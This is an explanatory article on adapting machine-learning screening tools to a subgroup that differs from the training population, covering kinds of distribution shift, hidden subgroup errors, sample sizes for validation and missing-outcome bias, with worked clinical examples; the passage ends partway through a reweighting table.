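# Adapting machine-learning screening tools to a subgroup that differs from the training population

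## Screening tools, subgroups and the kinds of distribution shift

A screening tool sorts a large number of people, most of whom do not have the condition, into a small group who should have further testing and a large group who don't need it. A machine-learning screening tool sorts them with a statistical model fitted to past records with known outcomes. Clinics use such tools to look for tuberculosis, cancer or heart disease, and banks use similar tools to score loan applicants for the risk of default.

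Developers tend to fit a screening tool on labelled records from a broad population, the source population, because that is where records are available. The people who use the tool often serve a narrower group, the target subgroup, such as the patients of a geriatric clinic or the residents of one district. This subgroup may have different features, a different rate of the condition, or a different relation between the features and the condition. Statisticians call any such difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. Adapting the tool means changing its threshold, scores or training data until it works in the target subgroup. Which change helps depends mostly on how the two populations differ and how much the user knows about the target.

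### From features to referral

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis is a good example of a screening tool because the World Health Organization (WHO) has reviewed it closely. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the software gives each digital image a numerical abnormality score, which is compared with a threshold set by the user to decide who goes on to further diagnostic evaluation. The features, written X, come from the image, and the outcome, written Y, is whether the person actually has tuberculosis. In other tools, X is a row of entries such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and symptoms. WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease* require a diagnostic test after every positive screen.

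Three proportions measure how well referrals agree with the results of a definitive test, called the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who score at or above the threshold. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who score below it. Positive predictive value is the share of people scoring at or above the threshold who have the condition.

Suppose a tool screens 100,000 adults, of whom 2% have a certain disease, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

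| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above threshold | 1,800 | 19,600 | 21,400 |
| Score below threshold | 200 | 78,400 | 78,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The tool cuts the number of confirmatory tests by almost four fifths and still detects nine in ten cases, although its positive predictive value is low, at 8.4% (1,800 of 21,400).

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, so neither depends on the columns' relative sizes. Positive predictive value is calculated along a row and depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* (2014) gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, whose positive predictive value is 40% where prevalence is 10% and about 83% where prevalence is 45%.

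Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, measured this effect for one X-ray program, using data from five community screening studies in South Africa. The program's scores run from 0 to 100, and its developers set the threshold at 50. A threshold of 10 gave 85% sensitivity and 54.1% specificity, while a threshold of 5 gave 90% and 44.9%. WHO's minimum for a screening test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so the program fell well short in this setting.

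The choice of threshold depends on its consequences. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour.

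Two further properties, discrimination and calibration, describe the scores themselves and don't depend on a threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking; the X-ray program in South Africa reached 0.83. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. For example, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the condition.

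A tool can discriminate well without being well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk in the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extreme risk against the surgery they need. Calibration also applies only to scores that are risks. An abnormality score of 5 out of 100 does not mean a 5% chance of tuberculosis, so calibration can't be assessed until someone has mapped scores to tuberculosis rates.

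### A subgroup to follow

Suppose a clinic for people over 70 adopts the tool from the table. People over 70 make up 5% of the source population, and 10% of them have the disease. The 100,000 adults therefore include 5,000 older people, of whom 500 have the disease, and 95,000 younger people, of whom 1,500 (1.6%) have it. The older group accounts for a quarter of all cases.

The developers fitted the tool on 10,000 source records with the same make-up, including 500 from people over 70, 50 of whom had the disease. The 90% and 80% are averages over all adults. Younger people make up 95% of those without the disease, so the specificity in particular almost entirely reflects how the tool performs on younger people.

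### Two ways to write one distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of features in the population. P(Y | X) is the chance of disease for a person with given features, which a risk score estimates. P(Y) is the prevalence. P(X | Y) is the mix of recorded features among people with the disease and among people without it. Since the score is computed from X, its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold depend only on P(X | Y). Each named kind of shift is a change in one factor of a pair, either P(X) and P(Y | X) or P(Y) and P(X | Y), while the other factor stays fixed.

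Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. People with the same features have the same risk in both populations, so a tool that estimated every risk correctly would remain correct, but few tools are that accurate. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) shows that an over-simple model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, may fit well only where the source records lie and predict poorly for a target population whose features lie elsewhere. Sensitivity and specificity can change even for a model that estimates every risk correctly, because P(X | Y) generally changes along with P(X).

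Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed: the disease is more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. It also arises by design. Dockès and colleagues note that researchers often over-represent a rare condition in the training data so as to have enough cases. Sensitivity and specificity carry over under label shift, but the risks do not. Bayes' rule in odds form shows why:

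odds of disease given x = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)]

Label shift multiplies the prior odds (the left-hand bracket) by the same number for everybody and leaves the likelihood ratio (the right-hand bracket) unchanged. If prevalence rises from 2% to 10%, the prior odds go from 2/98 to 10/90, so each person's odds of disease rise 5.4-fold. One set of risk scores therefore cannot in general be calibrated for both populations, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. The exception is a set of features that separates cases from non-cases perfectly. The likelihood ratio is then zero or infinite, so the change in prevalence doesn't alter anyone's risk, and it counts as both covariate shift and label shift. No real screening tool has such features. González and colleagues also list other names for label shift, including prior probability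 shift, target shift and global drift.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) that a change in prevalence does not account for, so P(X | Y) changes too. People with the same recorded features now have a different chance of the outcome. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes this shift in cancer data to differing standards of care between centres and to prognostic factors missing from the dataset, such as genomic alterations. Differences in measurement can also cause concept shift. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the data, but this has little effect, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Changes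 in how the outcome is defined can also cause concept shift. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, a different set of patients counted as having sepsis.

Real populations seldom change one factor at a time. WHO treats community screening and triage (sorting people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors) as separate uses of the X-ray software, for reasons that fall under more than one of the categories above. Tuberculosis prevalence is typically under 5% in screening and 10–20% in triage, which is a change in P(Y). Screening also picks up earlier disease with fainter signs on the image, which is a change in P(X | Y). Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both covariate and label shift.

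The type of shift also depends on which features the tool uses. The clinic's patients are a subset of the source population selected by age. If age is one of the features, selecting by age cannot change P(Y | X), so the shift is a pure covariate shift. If age is not a feature, a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same blood results have the same x. The chance of disease at that x is then higher in the clinic than in the source population, although the disease itself has not changed. This is label shift if the blood results of cases look alike at all ages and those of non-cases do too. Otherwise, it is concept shift. To name the shift, a deployer therefore needs the tool's list of inputs as well as a description of the two populations.

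### Group-label shift

Which factor is likely to stay fixed depends partly on the direction of causation. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish causal prediction, which predicts effects from causes, and anticausal prediction, which predicts causes from effects. Recognising a melanoma from a photograph is anticausal because the cancer produces the lesion's appearance, so label shift is a natural assumption. Covariate shift suits causal prediction.

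Screening tools usually mix the two. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, split the features into X₁, demographic attributes such as age and sex, and X₂, signs of disease such as X-rays and biomarkers. A disease does not cause a person's age, so label shift is implausible for X₁. Biomarkers do not cause the disease, which makes covariate shift implausible for X₂. They propose a weaker condition:

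P(X₂ | Y, X₁) is the same in source and target.

Within each group, people with the disease look as they did in the source population, and so do people without it. The size of each group and the prevalence inside it may change. Older cases may look different from younger ones, as long as the difference is the same in both populations. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, had earlier stated a more general version, sparse joint shift, in which a few features shift together with the outcome and the analyst does not need to know in advance which ones.

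The condition fixes what happens to a person's risk. Within a group, Bayes' rule takes the same form as before, and only the prior odds of that group can change:

target odds given x = source odds given x × (target odds in the group / source odds in the group)

*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) proves this for any number of outcome classes and gives an example with two equally large age groups. In the source population, 40% of people over 40 have a disease and 20% of the rest do. In the target population, the figures are 50% and 10%. Overall prevalence is 30% in both populations, so a correction for label shift would change nothing. But if two people, one from each group, both have a source risk of 40%, the older one's risk in the target population is 50% and the younger one's is 23%.

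The kinds of shift then line up by what they do to the odds of disease for a person with given features.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Odds of disease at given features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | unchanged |
| Label | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | multiplied by one number for everybody |
| Group-label | P(X₁, Y) | P(X₂ \| Y, X₁) | multiplied by one number per group |
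| Concept | P(Y \| X) and P(X \| Y) | nothing guaranteed | can change by any amount |

For the clinic in the running example, group-label shift holds automatically if its patients are an ordinary sample of the source population's over-70s. Otherwise it has to be assumed, for example if the patients are over-70s from another region where the prevalence is 15%. The assumption fails if the clinic sees disease at an earlier stage than the source hospitals did, or measures the biomarkers on a different machine.

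### Is the subgroup in the source data?

A subgroup may be recorded in the source data or missing from them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems for distribution shift, distinguishes the two cases. In "subpopulation shift", the source data contain every group found in the target data, but in different proportions. In "domain generalization", the target domain is absent from the source data, as when researchers train a model on tissue images from some hospitals and test it on images from another.

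*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the source and the target as mixtures of the same groups with different shares. In the running example, the groups are defined by age and disease, and their shares are as follows.

| Group | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70, disease | 1.5% | 0% |
| Up to 70, no disease | 93.5% | 0% |
| Over 70, disease | 0.5% | 10% |
| Over 70, no disease | 4.5% | 90% |

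If the developers had enrolled only adults up to 70, the last two source shares would be zero, and no choice of weights could turn the source mixture into the target one. Dockès and colleagues make the same point with a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. The tool's outputs for people over 70 would be extrapolation, and a user would need outside data or a strong assumption to trust them. Yang and colleagues consider this case the harder one and the more common in real data.

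A subgroup may appear in the training data in only small numbers, such as fifty cases, and a model with many parameters may learn little from them. The source data may also include older people without recording their age. Their records affected the fit, but nobody can identify them to test the tool on that group.

### What the user knows about the target

Sometimes the user knows only attributes and summaries of the target population, for example that the patients are over 70 and that a survey found a prevalence of 10%. Under label shift, the correction requires only the prevalence. Dockès and colleagues note that a few labelled examples are often enough to estimate it, because the outcome is usually a single yes or no. But a summary gives little information about how the other features combine in the target population.

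More often the clinic has its own unlabelled records, which contain features but no outcomes. It can use these to estimate P(X) in the target subgroup, which is enough to reweight the source data under covariate shift, but it cannot learn P(Y | X) from them alone. In an extreme case given by Chen and colleagues, the features have exactly the same distribution in both populations, so someone looking at features alone would report no shift, even though the true risks could be anything. Estimating P(Y | X) therefore requires an assumption about the kind of shift, and the records may not show which assumption is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes conditions under which data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

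Only labelled records, which include a reference-test result, directly show the relation between features and outcome in the target. They are expensive to collect because a clinic must test about 500 people to find 50 cases at 10% prevalence, and about 2,500 at 2%. They are also rarely a fair sample. Castro and colleagues observe that doctors refer patients for biopsy only when a skin lesion already looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions does not represent lesions in general. Similarly, a clinic that gives the reference test only to people who score above the threshold will not find out how many cases scored below it.

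The clinic in the running example starts with the attribute, the prevalence and the 500 labelled source records of people over 70. The model was trained on those records, and Dockès and colleagues warn that a model's error on its own training examples can greatly underestimate its error on new people.

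## How a tool that works on average fails in a subgroup

The source sensitivity, specificity and AUC are averages, so they can be high even if the tool does badly on people over 70. The clinic needs to know how badly the tool could do in this group despite good averages, and what could cause it.

### How an average hides a small group

Let R be the average error of a tool, such as the share of people it puts on the wrong side of the threshold. If groups with shares π₁, π₂, … make up the population, and the tool's error rates in them are R₁, R₂, …, then

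R = π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + …

In the running example, the tool misclassifies 19,800 of the 100,000 source adults (200 missed cases and 19,600 false alarms), or 19.8%. Suppose its sensitivity is only 75% and its specificity 60% among the 5,000 people over 70. It then misclassifies 1,925 of them (38.5%) and 17,875 of the 95,000 younger adults (18.8%). The older group's error rate is about twice the younger group's, but it raises the overall rate by only one percentage point.

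Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, work out how the average changes when the group error rates stay the same but the shares change:

R(target) − R(source) = [π₁(target) − π₁(source)] × R₁ + [π₂(target) − π₂(source)] × R₂ + …

With two groups, the overall error rate changes by the increase in one group's share multiplied by its error rate minus the other group's. Older people make up 5% of the source population and 100% of the clinic's patients, and the two groups' error rates differ by 19.7 points, so the overall rate rises by 0.95 × 19.7 = 18.7 points, to 38.5%. With any number of groups, the change can't exceed the proportion of the population that moves between groups multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. These calculations assume that older people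 at the clinic resemble older people in the source population. If they come from another region, the error rate could be higher than in any source group.

Sensitivity and specificity are averages of the same kind, with different weights. A group's weight in sensitivity is its share of the cases, and its weight in specificity is its share of the people without the disease. People over 70 have a weight of 25% in sensitivity but only 4.6% in specificity. Even if the tool referred everyone over 70 without the disease, overall specificity would fall only from 80% to about 77%. Overall AUC depends even less on how well the tool ranks people over 70 against each other, which is the only ranking the clinic uses. Both people are over 70 in only 1.1% of the source pairs of a case and a non-case.

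Developers could avoid the problem by publishing results for each group, but many don't. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, a 2026 review of tools already in use, rates demographic reporting as the weakest part of the evidence. Only one tool, SenseToKnow, had explicit evidence of stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.

### What the clinic would see

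Suppose the clinic screens 10,000 people over 70, of whom 1,000 have the disease. Its results depend on whether the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in this group as in the source population.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 900 | 100 | 1,800 | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 900 | 100 | 3,600 | 20% |
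| 75% | 80% | 750 | 250 | 1,800 | 29% |
| 75% | 60% | 750 | 250 | 3,600 | 17% |

Five causes can lie behind such results, sometimes several at once.

### A different prevalence

If the disease is more common among older people but looks the same in them, this is label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC carry over, and the first row of the table shows the clinic's results. Positive predictive value is 33%, up from 8.4% in the source population. But of the 7,300 people below the threshold, 100 (1.4%) have the disease, compared with 0.25% in the source population, so a low score is much less reassuring. Any risks the tool reports will also be too low, unless age is one of its features.

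In a group where the disease is rarer, the main problem is instead false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the tool would find 45 cases per 10,000 people and raise 1,990 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 2.2%.

### Healthy people who look ill

A blood marker may rise with age even in people who don't have the disease. More healthy older people then score above the threshold, and specificity falls. If it falls to 60%, the clinic's false alarms double to 3,600, and only one in five people referred has the disease.

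Software that screens text for AI authorship has had this problem. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. Humans wrote all the essays, so every flag was a false alarm. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. The researchers attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary.

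When ChatGPT changed the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors' false-positive rate fell to 12%. The rate rose to 57% for the American essays when ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary. The drop is better evidence that vocabulary affects the detectors, because they had some reason to flag any essay that ChatGPT had reworded.

Some later detectors do much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, on essays that applicants to a US master's programme wrote before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, these applicants probably write better English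 than many TOEFL candidates, and the rates count only the strictest labels. With the loosest labels, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay was about ten times as high. Length may matter too. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a finding by Turnitin, which sells a detector, that the gap between native and non-native writers existed only in texts under 300 words.

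The improvement does not hold for every detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, although part of this range may come from using the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector. Professional editing lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector and raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for another. Detectors therefore differ in whose writing they misclassify as machine-generated, so a good result for one is little evidence about another.

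Face search by UK police had a similar fault. Forces compare a suspect's image with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system at a low threshold setting and measured its false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. News reports in the AI Incident Database give rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% average hides a large difference between Black men, at 0.4%, and Black women, at 9.9%.

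Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces had pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A later report in the AI Incident Database notes that the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias. That finding is less reassuring if the test was small, because a small test can miss a large difference.

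### Cases with fainter or different signs

If the disease looks milder or different in older people, cases score lower and sensitivity falls. At 75% sensitivity, the clinic misses 250 cases instead of 100. A clinic that tests only the people it refers can easily overlook this, because false alarms stay at 1,800 and positive predictive value falls only from 33% to 29%.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that models tested on independent NHS hospital data missed a larger share of COVID-19 cases among women than among men. The difference in AUC was statistically significant for five of the ten models. Either fainter signs of the disease in women or a shortage of women in the training data would explain this.

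A measure that combines the two kinds of error can't show which one has grown. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a study by Glocker and colleagues, who set one threshold that gave a 20% false-positive rate across the whole cohort. They calculated sensitivity minus the false-positive rate in each subgroup. For fluid around the lungs, this difference was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across subgroups. For X-rays with no abnormal finding, it was 6.8–7.8% lower for women. In the running example, the same measure falls from 0.70 to 0.50 if specificity drops to 60%, and to 0.55 if sensitivity drops to 75%. The clinic would want to raise the threshold in the first case and lower it in the second.

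### A missing variable

Concept shift can arise when the features omit a strong influence on the outcome. A subgroup's observed outcome rate then differs from the rate the tool predicts from its features. The tool's ranking is often less accurate as well.

One example is the eFalls score, which uses 75 features, including age, medication count and diagnoses, to predict whether someone will need emergency or hospital care for a fall or fracture within a year. Its developers fitted it to health records of people aged 65 and over in Wales. In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026) applied the published formula unchanged to 32,410 people aged 18–65, all patients of an NHS trust in northern England that provides mental health and learning disability services. The table compares them with the older adults in Bradford on whom the developers validated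 the score.

| Group | People | Had a fall | AUC | Observed falls / predicted falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults, Bradford | 81,685 | 2.9% | 0.825 | 0.43 |
| Working-age adults | 32,410 | 2.1% | 0.777 | 1.60 |
| – with a learning disability | 1,771 | 9.2% | 0.707 | 5.76 |
| – without | 30,639 | 1.7% | 0.795 | 1.30 |

Falls were rarer among the working-age patients than in the development data, where 4.9% of people had one. The score still predicted too few falls for the working-age patients, although the lower prevalence alone would suggest an overestimate. It may have predicted too few because the formula's weight for age comes from people over 65 and doesn't describe how risk changes earlier in life.

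Learning disability is not one of the 75 features. The score predicted about 28 falls among the 1,771 people with a learning disability, and 163 occurred. This group is 5.5% of the cohort but accounts for more than half of the falls that the score failed to predict. Its average predicted risk was 1.6%, well below the 10–25% thresholds at which the developers had considered preventive action. Few of these patients would have qualified, although nearly one in ten had a fall that needed hospital care. A higher prevalence alone would not have lowered the AUC, so the features were probably less informative in this group.

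Chen, Marino and colleagues say they then corrected the predictions with a single adjustment fitted to the whole cohort. They report that observed and predicted falls matched exactly in every subgroup afterwards. One adjustment can't achieve that when the original ratios of observed to predicted falls range from 1.30 to 5.76. Raising everyone's predicted risk by 60%, for example, would still leave people with a learning disability falling 3.6 times as often as predicted. The reported figures probably come from a separate adjustment for each subgroup.

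A tool can also predict the wrong rate for a subgroup without ranking its members any less accurately. Women in the cohort had 2.06 times as many falls as predicted and men 1.21 times, but the AUC was 0.78 for both.

### Too few training records

If the training data include only 50 cases in people over 70, a flexible model may apply patterns from younger people to older ones. This results in poor ranking within the subgroup. Sensitivity and specificity can both be worse, and no threshold restores both.

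Kim and colleagues simulated this with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that predicts the outcome for a new record by comparing it with labelled ones. Two majority groups supplied 90% of the labelled records and two minority groups 10%, while all four were equally common in the test data. Accuracy averaged 66% across the groups but was only 31% in the worst one. TabPFN gives each labelled record a weight in the prediction. For a typical person from a majority group, 97% of the weight went to records from the same group, compared with 23% for a typical person from a minority group.

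A group's share of the training data matters as well as its number of records. Kim and colleagues prove this for two groups when a developer picks the model with the lowest average loss from a fixed set. Raising the majority's share then never reduces the minority's disadvantage, meaning its loss minus the majority's. To prove this, they take the best model for each of two mixtures of the groups. Each model must do at least as well on its own mixture as the other model does, and adding the two inequalities gives the result. Collecting more data in the same proportions therefore won't close the gap unless the set contains a model that suits both groups.

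But models don't always perform worse in small subgroups. Libin, Treitler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Reducing Subgroup Disparity in AI Models*, used survey data on 9,935 US children to predict which of them had ever tested positive for COVID-19. They fitted 50 models, using five algorithms on ten random splits of the data, and compared each model's overall AUC with its AUC in 12 subgroups, each under 15% of the sample. The subgroup's AUC was lower in 50.7% of comparisons. The researchers call such disparities prevalent, but chance alone would produce a lower subgroup AUC in about half of comparisons.

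The average gap was 0.01, but individual gaps ranged from 0.41 worse to 0.29 better. Such extremes are unsurprising because each model was tested on a tenth of the children, which included about 25 of the 250 Native American children in the sample, perhaps six or seven of them with a positive test. The models were also weak for everybody, with an average AUC of 0.58 to 0.64 depending on the algorithm.

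Four subgroups had significantly lower AUCs than the whole sample, by 0.02–0.05: non-citizens, Black children, Native American children and children in "good" health (as opposed to very good or excellent). These results are shaky because the ten splits reuse the same children, so the tests exaggerate the amount of evidence. Also, the reported average AUC for Native American children, 0.67, is above the overall average, so their gap may have the wrong sign.

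A model's AUC can also be misleadingly high in a subgroup. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examines a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, yet the AUC was substantially higher for them than for White patients. The gap shrank when the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, as it did for a second model, so at least part of the gap came from differences in the mix of patients.

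## Measuring performance in the subgroup, before and after adapting

To find out how the tool performs on its own patients, the clinic needs reference-test results from people whose records were not used to fit or adapt the tool. This rules out the 500 source records of people over 70, which were used to fit it. The clinic needs the same kind of results after any adaptation to find out whether the change helped.

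### How many cases an estimate needs

Suppose the clinic gives the reference test to 500 new patients, whatever their scores. At 10% prevalence, about 50 of them have the disease. If the tool detects 45 of the 50, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. A true sensitivity of 75% is unlikely, but the tool may still miss one case in five. The specificity estimate is more precise because it is based on the 450 patients without the disease. If 360 of them score below the threshold, the estimated specificity is 80%, with an interval of 76% to 83%.

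The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, so rare conditions need large studies. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* uses a standard formula by Buderer:

cases needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / W²

people needed = cases needed / prevalence

Se is the expected sensitivity, and W is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a W of five percentage points, the formula gives 139 cases. The formula is an approximation, and the exact method described in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives 158. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency that makes some malaria drugs dangerous, also gives 158.

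| Cases tested | Approximate interval if the tool detects 90% | People to test at 10% prevalence | People to test at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 158 | 84–94% | 1,580 | 7,900 |
| 417 | 87–93% | 4,170 | 20,850 |

Showing that two groups differ takes even more cases. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% needs about 680 cases in each group, which means enrolling about 6,800 older people if prevalence is 10%. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used synthetic patients to stress-test a procedure for auditing clinical risk models. They point out that when an audit finds no disparity, the result looks the same whether there is none, the analysis examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

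Measuring calibration usually takes more cases than measuring sensitivity. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 deterioration model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without it. For this model, Riley and colleagues calculated that a study would need 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate, although 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC. The required number grows when the predicted risks are closer together, as they often are in a subgroup of similar people. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues,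 2025) gives calculations for models used with a cut-off.

A clinic with few cases can use information from other people to help estimate performance in the subgroup. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines a subgroup's own result with a prediction based on other subgroups. On six of eight tasks with tabular data, the combination was at least as precise as either estimate alone. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates the chance of the outcome from several models' scores and uses it to fill in missing labels. On hospital records, this cut the error of subgroup estimates 2.4-fold for age groups and 5.3-fold for sex, compared with using the labelled records alone. However, the method assumes that a given set of scores means the same risk in every group, so it could miss the failure that the clinic is looking for.

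### Outcomes known only for some people

Everyone in the 500-patient study got the reference test, but routine records have results only for the patients doctors chose to test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, study this "selective labels" problem, which also affects lenders, who see repayment only from applicants they lent to. Tested and untested people can differ in ways the records don't capture, such as how much pain a patient seems to be in.

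The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have the disease, and the tool's true sensitivity is 75% and its specificity 80%. The tool refers 2,550 people, and the reference test finds 750 cases among them. Doctors also test 200 low scorers who look ill and find 30 more cases. The other 220 cases never enter the clinic's records, so the tool appears to have caught 750 of 780 cases, a sensitivity of 96%.

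The most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of the low scorers. If the clinic tests one in ten of the 7,450 people below the threshold, or 745 extra tests, it should find about 25 cases. Multiplying by ten gives 250 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 75%, with an interval of roughly 67% to 82%. Doctors can still test anyone who worries them, but only the randomly chosen people count towards the estimate of missed cases. The clinic could also sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common, as long as it weights each sampled person by the inverse of their chance of selection.

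If extra testing is impossible, outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible sensitivities. If a survey found 10% prevalence among comparable patients, we would expect 1,000 cases in the 10,000, so 750 detected cases again mean a sensitivity of 75%. This estimate depends heavily on the prevalence figure. If the true prevalence is 8%, the sensitivity is 94%, and if it is 12%, the sensitivity is 63%.

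Balachandar and colleagues build the same kind of knowledge into a statistical model. In their model, a person's risk depends on recorded features and an unrecorded component. The chance of being tested rises with risk but also depends on factors such as screening policy. A prevalence constraint fixes the overall disease rate, and an expertise constraint assumes that some features, such as height in the case of cancer, affect the chance of being tested only through their effect on risk.

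The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a research cohort. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. The researchers constrained the model to an overall cancer rate of 2%. Without this constraint, the model estimated that risk first rises and then falls with age, contrary to earlier research. Women who have a mammogram well before the routine screening age of 50 are at unusually high risk, so the youngest tested women did not represent the untested women.

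With the constraints, the model could rank untested women by risk to some extent. Among those who attended a later follow-up visit, the fifth with the highest estimated risk had 2.5 times the cancer rate of the fifth with the lowest (4.1% against 1.6%). This supports the ranking but not the absolute level of risk, which depends on the 2% figure. That figure came from published incidence statistics, but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes UK Biobank as "a highly selective cohort".

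### Estimates from unlabelled target records

A clinic may have no reference-test results, only its own patients' features and a set of labelled source records. Whether the tool's source performance carries over to the clinic then depends on features associated with the size of its errors, which *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls prediction error modifiers. If such a feature is more common in the clinic than in the source data, the source error rate is a misleading estimate of the clinic's.

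Suppose the tool makes errors more often in people with kidney disease, which is more common at the clinic. The clinic has 1,000 labelled source records of people over 70 that the developers did not use to fit the tool, and 500 unlabelled records of its own.

| | Source records | Misclassified | Clinic records | Weight per source record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kidney disease | 800 | 120 (15%) | 250 | 250/800 = 0.3125 |
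| Kidney disease | 200 | 80 (40%) | 250 | 250/200 = 1.25 |

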